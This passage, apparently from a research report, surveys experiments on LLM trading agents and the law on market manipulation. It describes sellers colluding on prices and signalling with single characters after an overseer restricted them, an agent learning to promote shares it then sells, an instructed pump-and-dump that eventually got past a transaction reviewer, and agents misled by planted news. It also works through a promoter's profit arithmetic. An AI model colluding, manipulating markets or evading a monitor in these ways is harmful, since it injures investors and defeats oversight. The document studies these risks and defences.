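In the experiments above, the agents mostly had to infer each other's intentions from prices and orders. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers message each other. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, as on most exchanges. Five sellers, each with a cost of $80 a lot, faced five buyers who valued a lot at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds.

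The main comparisons used GPT-4.1 sellers. In some sessions, an overseer agent read the sellers' messages, and the sellers were told that collusion could cost them their trading licences. If the overseer found clear collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters. In other sessions, the sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission any that failed to maintain healthy margins.

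| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers clearly tried to coordinate more when they could message each other. Their asks were higher and grew more alike, and another model rated their private reasoning higher for coordination. The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap.

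Sellers that coordinated more earned less. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers held out for prices that buyers refused to pay. Buyers lose even if the cartel fails, because they miss trades that would have benefited both sides.

Oversight lowered prices by more than chance would explain. After the overseer restricted them, sellers kept trying to coordinate using single characters such as a downward arrow, but their asks spread out again. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the lost messages. Oversight had almost no effect on prices once the chief executive applied pressure. In the same message, the chief executive told sellers that management would score them on their average price, so each had a reason to ask for more even without coordinating.

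Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, which is questionable. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, all of them would trade at any price between $80 and $100, and $90 is just the price that splits the gain equally. Comparing sessions with and without messages therefore gives better evidence than comparing prices with $90.

### What uncollusive LLM traders do

Even a well-defined competitive price can be a poor baseline for language models. In 1962 Vernon Smith showed that people in a double auction quickly approach the competitive price, although each knows only their own cost or valuation. This result comes mostly from the rules of the auction. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, recounts a later finding that even programs bidding at random captured nearly as much of the available gains as people did, provided they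 couldn't trade at a loss.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated Smith's experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model and unable to send messages. Their costs and valuations ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, so the competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00. The table shows the last of five rounds, averaged over ten runs for the models. Price dispersion is the typical distance of trade prices from $2.00, as a percentage.

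| Traders | Average price | Price dispersion | Trades | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | $2.03 | 3.5% | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

No model fully reached the competitive outcome, and only the smallest moved steadily towards it. Agents usually improved on the best offer by one cent. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap between bid and ask had nearly closed, and many rounds ended before they traded. Each round allowed 300 turns, or about 14 per agent, which isn't many for closing a wide gap one cent at a time. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have produced more trades.

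Agrawal and colleagues give one-cent steps as an example of how sellers might signal a wish to cooperate. Here, agents that couldn't talk made the same steps, and buyers made them as well as sellers. Prices ended above $2.00 with two models and below it with the third, so sellers didn't consistently benefit. An investigator who found slow, one-cent price changes on ROAR would need to know how the same models trade when they have no chance to collude.

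### Public commentary as the channel

No published experiment appears to have tested whether trading agents collude through posts that everyone can read. The sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' study wrote only to each other, as did the sellers who formed cartels by chat in the earlier auction study.

Tran and Yu let pairs of traders exchange one short message per period in the Kyle market. When Qwen3-8B agents could also see each other's orders, 84% of their messages proposed acting together, excluding messages that reported a value of zero. But they usually proposed buying or selling more, whereas a cartel would trade less. Their average trading intensity rose from about 0.96 to 1.86, over two and a half times the competitive level, and they lost money. None threatened to punish a rival or responded to forced cheating. A small model may not understand how a trading cartel works, so these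 results are weak evidence of what a stronger one would do with the same channel.

If an informed agent publicly posts that ROAR is worth $51 before it buys, the market maker can read the post and raise the price immediately. The agent then loses its profit, and the price becomes more accurate. Reporting the trade afterwards costs the agent much less, because it has already bought.

Such reports could still help a cartel by making cheating visible, as they could for market makers. In Tran and Yu's tests, Qwen3-8B agents told to punish responded by 0.34 when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total, they responded by 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trades that agents publish on AI-Trader could supply the missing information, most reliably when they come directly from a brokerage account.

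Seeing a rival's orders was not enough to make uninstructed agents punish that rival. Published trades are therefore more likely to help agents that already have a reason to collude, from their training or their owners' instructions, than to give agents a reason to collude.

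## Pump-and-dump schemes with agents as promoters and as victims

In a pump-and-dump scheme, a promoter buys an asset, persuades others to buy it, and sells to them at the higher price. Unlike a cartel, the scheme doesn't need rivals to cooperate, so a single agent could run one if it can publish commentary and other traders act on it. Other agents could supply much of the demand. The scheme also works in reverse, when a trader shorts an asset, spreads bad news about it, and buys it back at the lower price, as Mark Jakob did with Emulex stock.

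### Where the profit comes from

In the thin market for ROAR described earlier, with 100 traders and δ = $10, buying a share raises the price by 10 cents and selling one lowers it by 10 cents. Suppose orders fill one share at a time, so a trader pays the average of the prices before and after its order.

1. The promoter buys 40 shares. The price rises from $50 to $54, and the promoter pays $52 a share on average.
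2. It posts that ROAR is about to win a large contract. Followers buy 60 shares at an average of $57, and the price reaches $60.
3. The promoter sells its 40 shares at an average of $58, and the price falls to $56.

The promoter earns 40 × ($58 − $52) = $240. More generally,

promoter's profit = promoter's shares × followers' shares × price impact per share

which here is 40 × 60 × $0.10. Without followers, the promoter would sell at the same average price it had paid, and fees would turn that into a loss. When the followers eventually sell, the price returns to $50 and they receive $53 a share on average. They lose 60 × ($57 − $53) = $240, exactly what the promoter gained.

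Price-sensitive followers limit the promoter's profit. Suppose they would buy 100 shares at $50, but ten fewer for every dollar the price has already risen. If the promoter buys 40 shares first, the followers buy 60, as above. The promoter can earn at most $250, by buying 50 shares. Momentum traders have the opposite effect because they buy more as the price rises. If they buy five shares for every $1 rise, the promoter's 40 purchases raise the price by $4 and attract 20 more shares of buying, so the promoter earns 40 × 20 × $0.10 = $80 without posting anything.

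In *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992), Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale distinguished information-based manipulation, which spreads false claims, from trade-based manipulation, which uses only buying and selling. They also described managers who change a company's value, for example by closing a factory after betting against its shares. Allen and Gale showed that trade-based manipulation can be profitable even when every other investor is rational. Investors can't tell whether a large buyer has good news or is only pretending to, so the price rises in both cases, and the pretender can sell before the truth comes out.

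Copy trading makes the promoter's task easier. Once followers have signed up, the promoter doesn't have to persuade anyone and can roughly predict how many shares they will buy.

### Why an occasional liar stays credible

Readers can take a very long time to stop listening to a commentator who lies, as Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque explained in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992). Even honest commentators are often wrong, so a false prediction could be an honest mistake.

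Suppose honest commentators are right 70% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information, but in a quarter of its posts, whenever that suits its trades, it says the opposite of what it believes. It is right 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time. A reader who starts with even odds that the commentator is honest should multiply those odds by 0.7/0.6 after a correct prediction and by 0.3/0.4 after a wrong one. A single wrong prediction lowers the reader's confidence that the commentator is honest only from 50% to 43%. Lowering it to 10% takes an average of about 97 posts, about 24 of them lies.

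If honest commentators were right only 55% of the time, which is probably closer to the truth for share prices, it would take about 1,700 posts. These figures assume a careful reader with a complete record of past predictions. A trading agent that finds one post through a search has no such record unless its harness supplies it. An agent can publish 1,700 posts much faster than a human commentator, but it can also abandon a discredited account and open another.

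### Instructed, learned and accidental promotion

An agent may promote a share and then sell it because its owner told it to, or because training for profit reinforced posts that moved prices in its favour. It may also do so by accident, for example if it misreads a filing, buys ROAR and publishes its mistaken reasoning. Followers buy, the price rises to the agent's usual target for taking profits, and the agent sells. The followers lose as much as they would have lost to a fraud, and the posts and trades may look identical.

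If an agent was told to promote a stock, the instruction will usually appear in its prompt. To tell learned promotion from an accident, one could give copies of the agent the same news but different holdings. If the agent is merely mistaken, the copies should write much the same post whether they own ROAR, have sold it short or have no position. Praise that depends on the holding suggests that the agent has learned to promote what it profits from. The test isn't conclusive, because a language model that reads in its own notes that it bought ROAR may defend the purchase just to be consistent.

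The cause also affects who is liable, but the experiments below concern what agents do. They include instructed and learned promotion, but nobody appears to have measured how often accidental promotion occurs.

### A trader that could choose the mood of its posts

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a trading program could learn promotion from training alone. About every 30 seconds, the reinforcement-learning program chose two numbers. One determined how many shares to buy or sell. The other was a sentiment from −1 to 1, which a small Llama 3.2 model turned into a social media post. The program's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Byrd gave it no other goal and no explanation of what the numbers did.

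A second trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute. It used another language model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative, then traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Both traders' orders went into a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one index fund over five days.

Byrd compared runs in which the program's posts reached the second trader with runs in which it could not post. With posts, the program's average daily profit rose about 50%, from $533 to $803, and was higher for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the program learned to manipulate the second trader through the sentiment of its posts.

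That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the 50% suggests. Daily profits varied so much that the $270 increase is only about 1.4 times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, so it could easily be due to chance. The second trader's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the replayed orders. Byrd also measured profits on the same hour of data used to train the program. When the program traded alone, it made over $500 on its training data but only about $20 in a later half hour. The paper reports profits but not whether the posts turned positive just before the program sold.

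The second trader followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to distrust the feed. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that learns, which would show how much manipulation readers tolerate before they ignore the posts.

The design is informative even if the size of the effect is uncertain. The program that chose the sentiment couldn't read, and the language model that wrote the posts had no information about the program's holdings. An inspector who examined only the language model would find requests for cheerful or gloomy posts about a stock, with no sign of a scheme. Byrd found in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning trader could discover spoofing in a similar way, and titled a later paper on agentic AI *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025). The developer doesn't intend such behaviour, but if profit reinforced it, the agent will repeat it, which makes it more dangerous than a single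 mistaken post.

### Bubbles that planning agents build together

Agents can also pump a price through trades alone. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes research with Goldstein and Ji on reinforcement-learning traders that plan ahead by estimating how today's trades will change their later opportunities. The simulated market contains a few of these traders, who act as informed speculators, along with momentum traders and arbitrageurs who bet against mispricing but have limited money.

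Without communicating, the speculators learned to buy aggressively at the same time, let the momentum traders push the price higher, and then sell together. They could also drive the price below the asset's value and then buy the asset back. In the same team's earlier experiments, traders without planning had colluded by trading less, but with planning and strong momentum trading, they colluded by trading more, which made prices more volatile and crashes more likely. In slides for the European Central Bank, Goldstein describes the selling phase as a "crash-like reversal".

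Cooperation of this kind should be hard to sustain. Suppose two speculators each buy 20 shares of ROAR at the same time, and the price rises from $50 to $54. Momentum traders then buy 20 shares, and the price reaches $56. If the speculators sell together, each earns $40. If one sells all its shares first, it earns $60 and the other earns $20. Each therefore has an incentive to sell early, which grows with the bubble. Dou calls this time inconsistency, because a plan that suits everyone at the start no longer does once the price has risen.

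Punishment is also difficult, because the others can do little to a speculator that spoils the plan before a large bubble has formed. According to Dou, the planning agents still discovered rules that use price movements as triggers, which are more elaborate versions of the price triggers in the team's earlier work.

The results depend on having enough momentum traders to exploit. LLM agents could be those traders, since Ouyang and Sui found that agents raised their forecasts after price rises even when fundamental value was constant. They would be less likely to act as the speculators without training, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with language models in that role. Tran and Yu's method of forcing one agent to deviate would also be a good test here of whether the planning agents punish an early seller or have only learned similar timing.

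### An instructed scheme and a check on each transaction

One possible safeguard against agent-run pump-and-dump schemes is to check each transaction before it reaches the exchange. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, tested this on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange with ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents could trade, send public and private messages, and launch their own tokens (tradable digital assets). One agent's prompt told it to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The small investors' prompts told them to rely on confident social signals, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent the scheme themselves.

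In four of the eight runs, another language model reviewed every proposed transaction and could allow, flag or block it. A flag recorded a suspicion but didn't stop the transaction. The reviewer judged only transactions, not messages. When reviewing a transaction, it saw a few of the agent's own recent messages but not the agent's assigned role or what other agents had written.

Li and colleagues reconstructed one scheme in detail. Each cycle represented an hour of market prices and gave every agent one turn.

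| Cycle | What happened | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent called GoldenWhale launched a token, kept about 35 million units and privately asked a promoter for help | Flagged |
| 2 | The promoter bought some, publicly predicted a three- to fivefold gain and privately planned its exit | Flagged |
| 2 | A small investor, HappyTrader, spent about $4,000 on the token and cited the promoter's analysis | Allowed |
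| 3 | GoldenWhale and the promoter tried to sell | Blocked |
| 3 | HappyTrader sold half its holding | Flagged |
| 49–52 | GoldenWhale tried to sell four more times | Blocked |
| 53 | GoldenWhale tried again, and its holding fell to zero | Flagged |

The reviewer recognised the scheme well enough to block GoldenWhale's sales five times, but each decision applied to only one request. On the sixth attempt, the reviewer classified the sale as a different kind of abuse and allowed it. The reviewer couldn't stop the promotion because it took place in messages.

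Across the four runs, the reviewer suspected some form of abuse in 2,878 of 5,435 transactions and blocked 503 of those, or 17.5%. It blocked 46% of the transactions it labelled as pump-and-dump but only 11% of those it labelled as coordinated manipulation. These percentages don't measure its accuracy, since the same model assigned the labels and made the decisions. Blocking an obvious sale is also easier to justify than blocking a purchase that looks suspicious only alongside another agent's messages.

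The checks may still have helped. In the runs with rising market prices, GoldenWhale's score rose by 5% and 9% with the reviewer, compared with 28% and 65% without it. There were only two runs of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance. The scheme also did not clearly hurt HappyTrader, the follower in the table. Its cash rose by about $4,100 in the cycle when it sold half its tokens, so it seems to have recovered what it spent. Li and colleagues therefore claim to have found the pattern of a pump-and-dump, but not a proven victim.

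A reviewer with more context would probably do better. The last sale would have been much easier to recognise if the reviewer had kept a record of GoldenWhale's blocked sales and read the promoter's messages.

### How a planted post reaches a trading decision

An agent that reads false posts can become a victim even if its owner has never heard of the promoter. Many trading systems divide the work among several LLM agents, so a false claim may pass through two or three summaries before the system trades on it. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the claim's influence remains after those steps.

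Their basic system had three analyst agents, one each for social media, news and company fundamentals. A coordinator combined the three reports into a forecast, and a risk controller approved the trade. The system ran on GPT-4o mini and traded Apple shares on historical data from November 2021. The experimenters planted strongly negative posts, which made up between 15% and 75% of what the social media analyst read. They then compared each forecast with one from a run without planted posts.

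The social media analyst's forecast fell by 0.78 points on the system's scale when 15% of the posts were false and by 1.41 when 75% were. The coordinator's forecast fell by 0.41 and 0.59 in the same two cases. The analysts who hadn't read the posts reduced the effect of the false claims, but about half of it still reached the coordinator. Planted posts with random sentiment did little harm, presumably because the positive and negative ones cancelled out.

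The experimenters also compared different ways of organising the agents. The table shows how much the negative posts changed the month's return, in percentage points, when they made up 60% of the social media feed. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Design | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | −6.2 | −5.2 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −4.3 | −5.4 |
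| Three analysts, two coordinators who confer | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| One coordinator argues for buying, one for selling | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Three coordinators, each comparing two kinds of source | −1.0 | −0.8 |

In the last two designs, a final agent combined the coordinators' views. With three coordinators, its instructions were to give less weight to any view that disagreed with the others. Dividing the work among analysts wasn't enough by itself, since with Qwen the basic team did no better than a single agent once planted posts made up 45% or more of the feed.

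The small losses in the fourth row may be partly due to luck. With GPT-4o mini, the negative posts lowered this design's final forecast by 0.55, nearly as much as the 0.64 for the basic team, yet it lost far less money. Apple's shares rose by about a tenth that month, so a system that started out more optimistic could lower its forecast by the same amount and still hold them. In a falling market, a design that discounts bad news might do worse than one that acts on it. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods and bear markets could give different results. The evidence for the three-coordinator design is stronger, because its final forecast also moved less, by 0.40.

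### Fabricated news and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a wider range of false claims on decisions about 15 US stocks. Unlike their crash simulation, this test measured how often fabricated text changes a single agent's decision. It assumed an attacker who could only post in public.

The main agent ran on GPT-4o mini. Fabricated news changed its decision 62% of the time, while text written to override its instructions did so only 14% of the time. The difference makes sense because the agent's job is to act on news. Its decision never changed in 150 repeated runs without added text. In separate tests built on particular kinds of event, 87% of the changed decisions matched the direction of the false report. Good news had more effect than bad news in every matched pair, probably because most of the agents had no shares to sell.

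More capable models were only partly safer. On five of the strongest texts and five stocks, the rate was 65% for GPT-4o mini, 44% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5. GPT-4o never changed its decision in response to fabricated agreement between several sources, but GPT-5 did in 40% of trials. That comparison rests on one text and 15 trials per model, so it mainly shows that greater capability doesn't guarantee protection.

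Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when a label marked the false item as adversarial, but it did in 46% of trials when the item appeared as an ordinary headline. A safety test that labels false items as adversarial could therefore make a model look immune when it isn't. This comparison used the false texts that had worked best on GPT-4o mini, so the 46% is weak evidence of how Claude would respond to a typical false post.

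Wang and Saxena then gave the same kinds of text to teams of agents. In a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to a trader. In a star, three analysts reported to an aggregator, who advised the trader. In a debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds before the trader acted.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Chain | 28% |
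| Star | 9% |
| Debate | 74% |

The false story appeared in some intermediate agent's output in every run, even with the star. The star worked because the aggregator compared the story with the other analysts' findings, and the trader received a cautious summary instead of an alarming claim. In the debate, repetition made the story look like a consensus. The same double counting can occur when several posts restate one report. Ross and colleagues found a similar problem when a whole market of agents read the same false commentary.

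Reluctance to trade doesn't fully explain the star's low rate, which was still about 10% when the researchers compared each team with its own decisions on clean news. The debate's rate rose to 84%. However, the researchers tested each arrangement with only five texts on eight stocks, and never included real reporting about the same company that contradicted the false claim. Adding up to 240 general market headlines made no difference, but a denial from the company might have.

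Instructions also affected how often agents changed their decisions, from 28% of the time for those told to trade conservatively to 70% for those told to trade aggressively. Agents mostly ignored false news about a different company. *AutoRedTrader* (2026), which generated subtler misinformation and refined it using the agent's responses, found that agents resisted it better when they could ground their decisions in price data. Price data should help against claims that prices contradict, but it may help less against a pump-and-dump, where the promoter's purchases have already made the price appear to confirm the story.

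Some failures build up over many decisions. *TradeTrap* (2025) found that a small disturbance to one component could spread through an agent's decision loop and leave it with extremely concentrated holdings and large losses. Its attacks interfered with parts of the system that an outsider could not normally reach, so they require more access than an attacker who can only post messages would have.

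False beliefs can also spread to agents that never saw the original text. In a setting outside finance, *Lying with Truths* (Hu, 2026) found that agents with planted false beliefs deceived the agents judging their conclusions more than 60% of the time. A promoter might therefore need to convince only the agent that writes the summary. The paper also found that models specialised in reasoning were easier to mislead than others.

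### What a promoter could earn from agents

A changed decision doesn't necessarily cost the victim money. Wang and Saxena also ran a two-month backtest on six stocks in which an agent read false good news day after day. Starting with $10,000, it ended an average of $1,309 ahead of an agent that didn't read the false news, because prices rose over the period. One stock accounted for most of that gain. The agent also took on more risk, and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper.

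The backtest replayed recorded prices, so it couldn't show the harm of a pump-and-dump, in which the victims' purchases inflate the price and the promoter sells to them. The formula from the start of this section gives a better idea of the money at stake. Suppose every 1,000 shares of ROAR bought adds 20 cents to the price, and a promoter buys 10,000 shares, raising it from $50 to $52. A false post then reaches 1,000 agents with $1,700 each, the average for Robinhood's agentic accounts, and 60% of them put all their money into ROAR. They buy about 18,900 shares and raise the price by another $3.78. The promoter then sells all 10,000 shares for a profit of about $37,800 on an investment of $510,000.

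That is a 7% return for what may be a few hours' work, but the promoter needs a lot of starting capital, and other traders could bet against the rise. The scheme is more attractive in a less liquid asset, where the promoter can buy most of the supply cheaply. Cryptocurrency tokens fit this description because anyone can create one and keep a large share of it.

### Tokens sold on the promise of an AI trader

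In cryptocurrency, an AI agent can also be what promoters sell. Since late 2024, many projects have issued tokens linked to agents that supposedly invest a pool of assets (a treasury). *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) analysed the public records of 11 such projects on the Solana blockchain and the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens.

By the end of February 2026, the treasuries had a net gain of $34.3 million, while token holders had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks. About 62% of wallets lost money and 28% gained. The top 1% of the winners, 2,590 wallets, received 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. This implies that the winners gained about $2.2 billion in total and the losers lost about $2.4 billion, both far more than the net loss.

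The tokens' prices had little to do with the agents' investments. The tokens of one project, Axelrod, were worth $22.7 million at their peak, while its treasury never held more than $2,244. It is also unclear how much the agents did. In a broader sample of ten projects, only three actively traded with pooled funds. Blockchain records show each transaction but not whether a program or a person initiated it. Developers of ElizaOS, a popular framework for building these agents, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

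These results resemble the aftermath of a pump-and-dump, in which a few early holders gain what later buyers lose. But an ordinary bubble produces the same pattern without any plan, and the whole cryptocurrency market was volatile, with Solana's token falling 54% from its peak during the study period. Yu and colleagues describe the outcome as a sign of an immature market and explicitly don't accuse the projects of engineering losses. Two of the three work for Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, so they may favour the milder interpretation, but their data don't establish intent.

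The method infers trades from daily balances, so it counts tokens received for free as purchases at that day's price. This would understate the profits of insiders who received tokens at launch.

The victims here were mostly people who invested because of a story about AI, and there is little sign that agents deceived them or one another. Investigators could find out whether some projects were deliberate schemes by comparing the timing of sales from the largest wallets with that of the projects' promotional posts. Both are largely public in cryptocurrency, whereas on a stock exchange only brokers and regulators can usually see who sold.

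## What manipulation law and market surveillance can reach

To punish a pump-and-dump in ROAR, a regulator has to prove what happened and, under many laws, what the promoter intended. Evidence of a human promoter's intent comes from messages, phone calls and the timing of trades, but a trading agent may have been instructed to promote ROAR, learned to do it, or done it by accident. Software can't be a defendant, so the regulator must also find a responsible person or company. Broker and exchange records document orders much better than the reasons for them.

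### Where the law requires intent and where effect is enough

Section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act forbids a series of trades that creates activity in a security or moves its price "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". Even very large purchases don't violate the section without that purpose. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the same Act, covers false statements, misleading half-truths and fraudulent schemes connected with a purchase or sale. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that violating the rule requires intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and appeals courts also accept extreme recklessness.

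In 2010 Congress banned spoofing in futures markets, which means placing bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before they trade. Cancelling alone isn't an offence, since market makers do it constantly. In the first criminal trial under the ban, the programmer who built Michael Coscia's trading software testified that Coscia wanted its large orders to act "like a decoy". A jury convicted Coscia in 2015. Prosecutors could prove intent partly because Coscia had to describe the scheme to get it built. An agent that learns from profit may start spoofing without its owner ever describing such a scheme, which would leave prosecutors without that kind of evidence.

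The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit, depends less on intent than American law does. The table compares their main tests.

| Rule | Conduct | Mental element or agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Trades that create activity or move the price | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Rule 10b-5 | Deception connected with a purchase or sale | Intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness |
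| US futures ban on spoofing | Bids and offers | Intent to cancel before execution |
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Restraint of trade | An agreement between separate parties |
| Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | Orders or trades that give false signals or hold a price at an artificial level | None, if that effect occurs or is likely |
| Article 12(1)(c) | Spreading false or misleading information | The person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading |
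| Article 12(2)(d) | Voicing an opinion while holding an undisclosed position, then profiting from its effect on the price | None stated |

Under Article 12(1)(a), a trader can escape liability by showing a legitimate reason and conformity with a market practice that the regulator accepts. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London held, under the UK's earlier rules, that misleading trades could be market abuse even if the trader didn't intend to mislead anyone. EU law requires most member states to make serious manipulation a crime, but only when it is intentional, so cases based on effect alone usually end in fines or bans rather than prison.

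### An agent told to promote its owner's holding

Suppose an owner buys ROAR, tells an agent to post that the company is about to win a large contract, and has the agent sell once the price rises. If the owner knows the claim is false, Rule 10b-5 applies just as if the owner had written the post. The prompt is strong evidence of intent. Section 9(a)(2) also applies if the owner bought the shares to get others to buy.

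An honest opinion is harder to prosecute in the US. Suppose the agent posts that ROAR looks cheap at $50, which its owner believes, but doesn't mention the plan to sell. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. The SEC would have to show that hiding the plan made the post misleading or was part of a fraudulent scheme, or that the owner had a duty to tell readers, as an investment adviser would.

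Article 12(2)(d) covers this situation, in which someone with access to the media, including the internet, takes a position in an asset, voices an opinion about it and profits from the opinion's effect on the price. It applies even if the opinion is sincere. The person avoids liability under this clause by disclosing the conflict of interest to the public at the same time, "in a proper and effective way". An agent on AI-Trader that publishes its purchases has partly disclosed its conflict, but a reader who sees only a separate strategy post may not know about those purchases. The EU's regulation on crypto-assets contains a nearly identical clause, which can also apply to promoters of the tokens described earlier.

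The agent's owner is the obvious defendant in both systems. A company that sold the agent as a tool for pumping shares could be liable too, but the supplier of a general-purpose model would usually know nothing about the scheme.

### An agent that learned to promote

Byrd's trading program chose the mood of its posts and was rewarded for profit, but it wasn't told to manipulate anyone. If its owner never read the posts, it would be hard to show that the owner intended to deceive readers or induce them to trade. The owner also may not count as the maker of the posts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the maker of a statement under Rule 10b-5 is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. Courts don't appear to have decided who that is when a program chooses both.

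The owner's defence weakens with time, because someone who has watched an agent praise shares and then sell them twenty times, and leaves it running, may be reckless. The SEC can also sue for negligence under two parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which cover false statements and deceptive practices in the sale of securities. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that neither part requires intent. The SEC might argue that a careful owner would have tested whether the agent's posts changed with its holdings. But courts generally don't let investors sue under section 17(a), so victims would still need to prove intent or recklessness to recover their losses under Rule 10b-5.

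The gap is wider for spoofing that an agent learns in futures markets, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has said that recklessness isn't enough for a spoofing violation. If an agent discovers that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable, and nobody asked for this or noticed it, the ban may not apply to anyone. Other rules on fraud and manipulation would still apply, but they also require proof of a certain state of mind.

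In the EU and the UK, the regulator could rely on the effect of the trades, or argue that the owner ought to have known the posts were misleading. Article 12(2)(c) also mentions algorithmic strategies that create false signals by placing and cancelling orders. The rules are broad enough to cover some unintentional conduct. An agent that buys ROAR after misreading a filing, publishes its reasoning and later takes profits meets nearly every element of Article 12(2)(d), although its owner could argue that the agent was not "taking advantage" of its access to readers.

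Whoever trained the trading program and chose its reward is a more plausible defendant than the supplier of the language model, which only wrote posts in the requested mood. If a company sold the finished program to thousands of customers, each customer might be innocent, and a case against the company would depend on what the company's tests had shown.

### Many agents that make the same mistake

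The forty agents that mistake the sale of a building for business growth have deceived nobody. US manipulation law requires intent or recklessness, so it doesn't apply to their purchases. The European test is based on effect, but it probably doesn't apply either, because the agents' owners wanted the shares and paid for them, which makes the purchases a true signal of demand. Anyone who planted a false report to cause the purchases would be liable, as Mark Jakob was for the Emulex hoax.

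A broker can be liable for poor controls even without any manipulation. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody had tried to manipulate the market, but Knight paid the SEC $12 million in 2013 for inadequate safeguards. The comparison with agents is limited because Knight's orders were plainly wrong for one firm to place, whereas each of the forty agents might place a modest order within its owner's mandate. In that case no person has broken a rule, and manipulation law doesn't require anyone to check how similar the agents' decisions are.

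### Two agents that hold back

Two informed agents that each buy 530 shares instead of 707 may earn a cartel's profit, but investors have no general duty to buy. The agents' trades are genuine, they have deceived nobody, and they didn't trade to induce others to trade. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that rivals who merely act alike don't violate it, even when each expects the other to do the same. European competition law also covers looser "concerted practices", but these still require some contact between rivals. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers people who dominate supply or demand "in collaboration", but two agents that never communicated would not be collaborating.

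The case against Nasdaq market makers shows how much collusion cases depend on evidence of communication. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many large stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. The Department of Justice sued 24 firms in 1996. It had recordings of traders pressing others not to narrow the spread, and the settlement required the firms to record and sample their traders' calls. If AI agents learned the same quoting pattern from prices alone, there would be no conversations to record.

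A public post could supply the missing communication. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Its chief executive had used an investor call to tell the company's only rival about its pricing plans. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, which can be an unfair method of competition even if nobody accepts. A market-making agent that posts tomorrow's spread and promises to match any cut would be doing something similar. Antitrust cases about securities face a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that securities regulation can displace antitrust law where the two conflict.

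Agents might also coordinate through a shared supplier. At the start of 2026, US law distinguished between rivals that bought the same pricing software and rivals that used it to pool private data or to carry out an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels hadn't restrained trade merely by licensing the same software. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. By contrast, the Department of Justice accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of using private data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the company's use of recent private data from those landlords. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and forbids coercing others to adopt its prices. The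 law also makes it easier to start lawsuits over such conspiracies.

Two agents that run on the same public model look more like the Las Vegas hotels than like RealPage's landlords, unless the model's supplier uses one market maker's unpublished quotes to advise another.

### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

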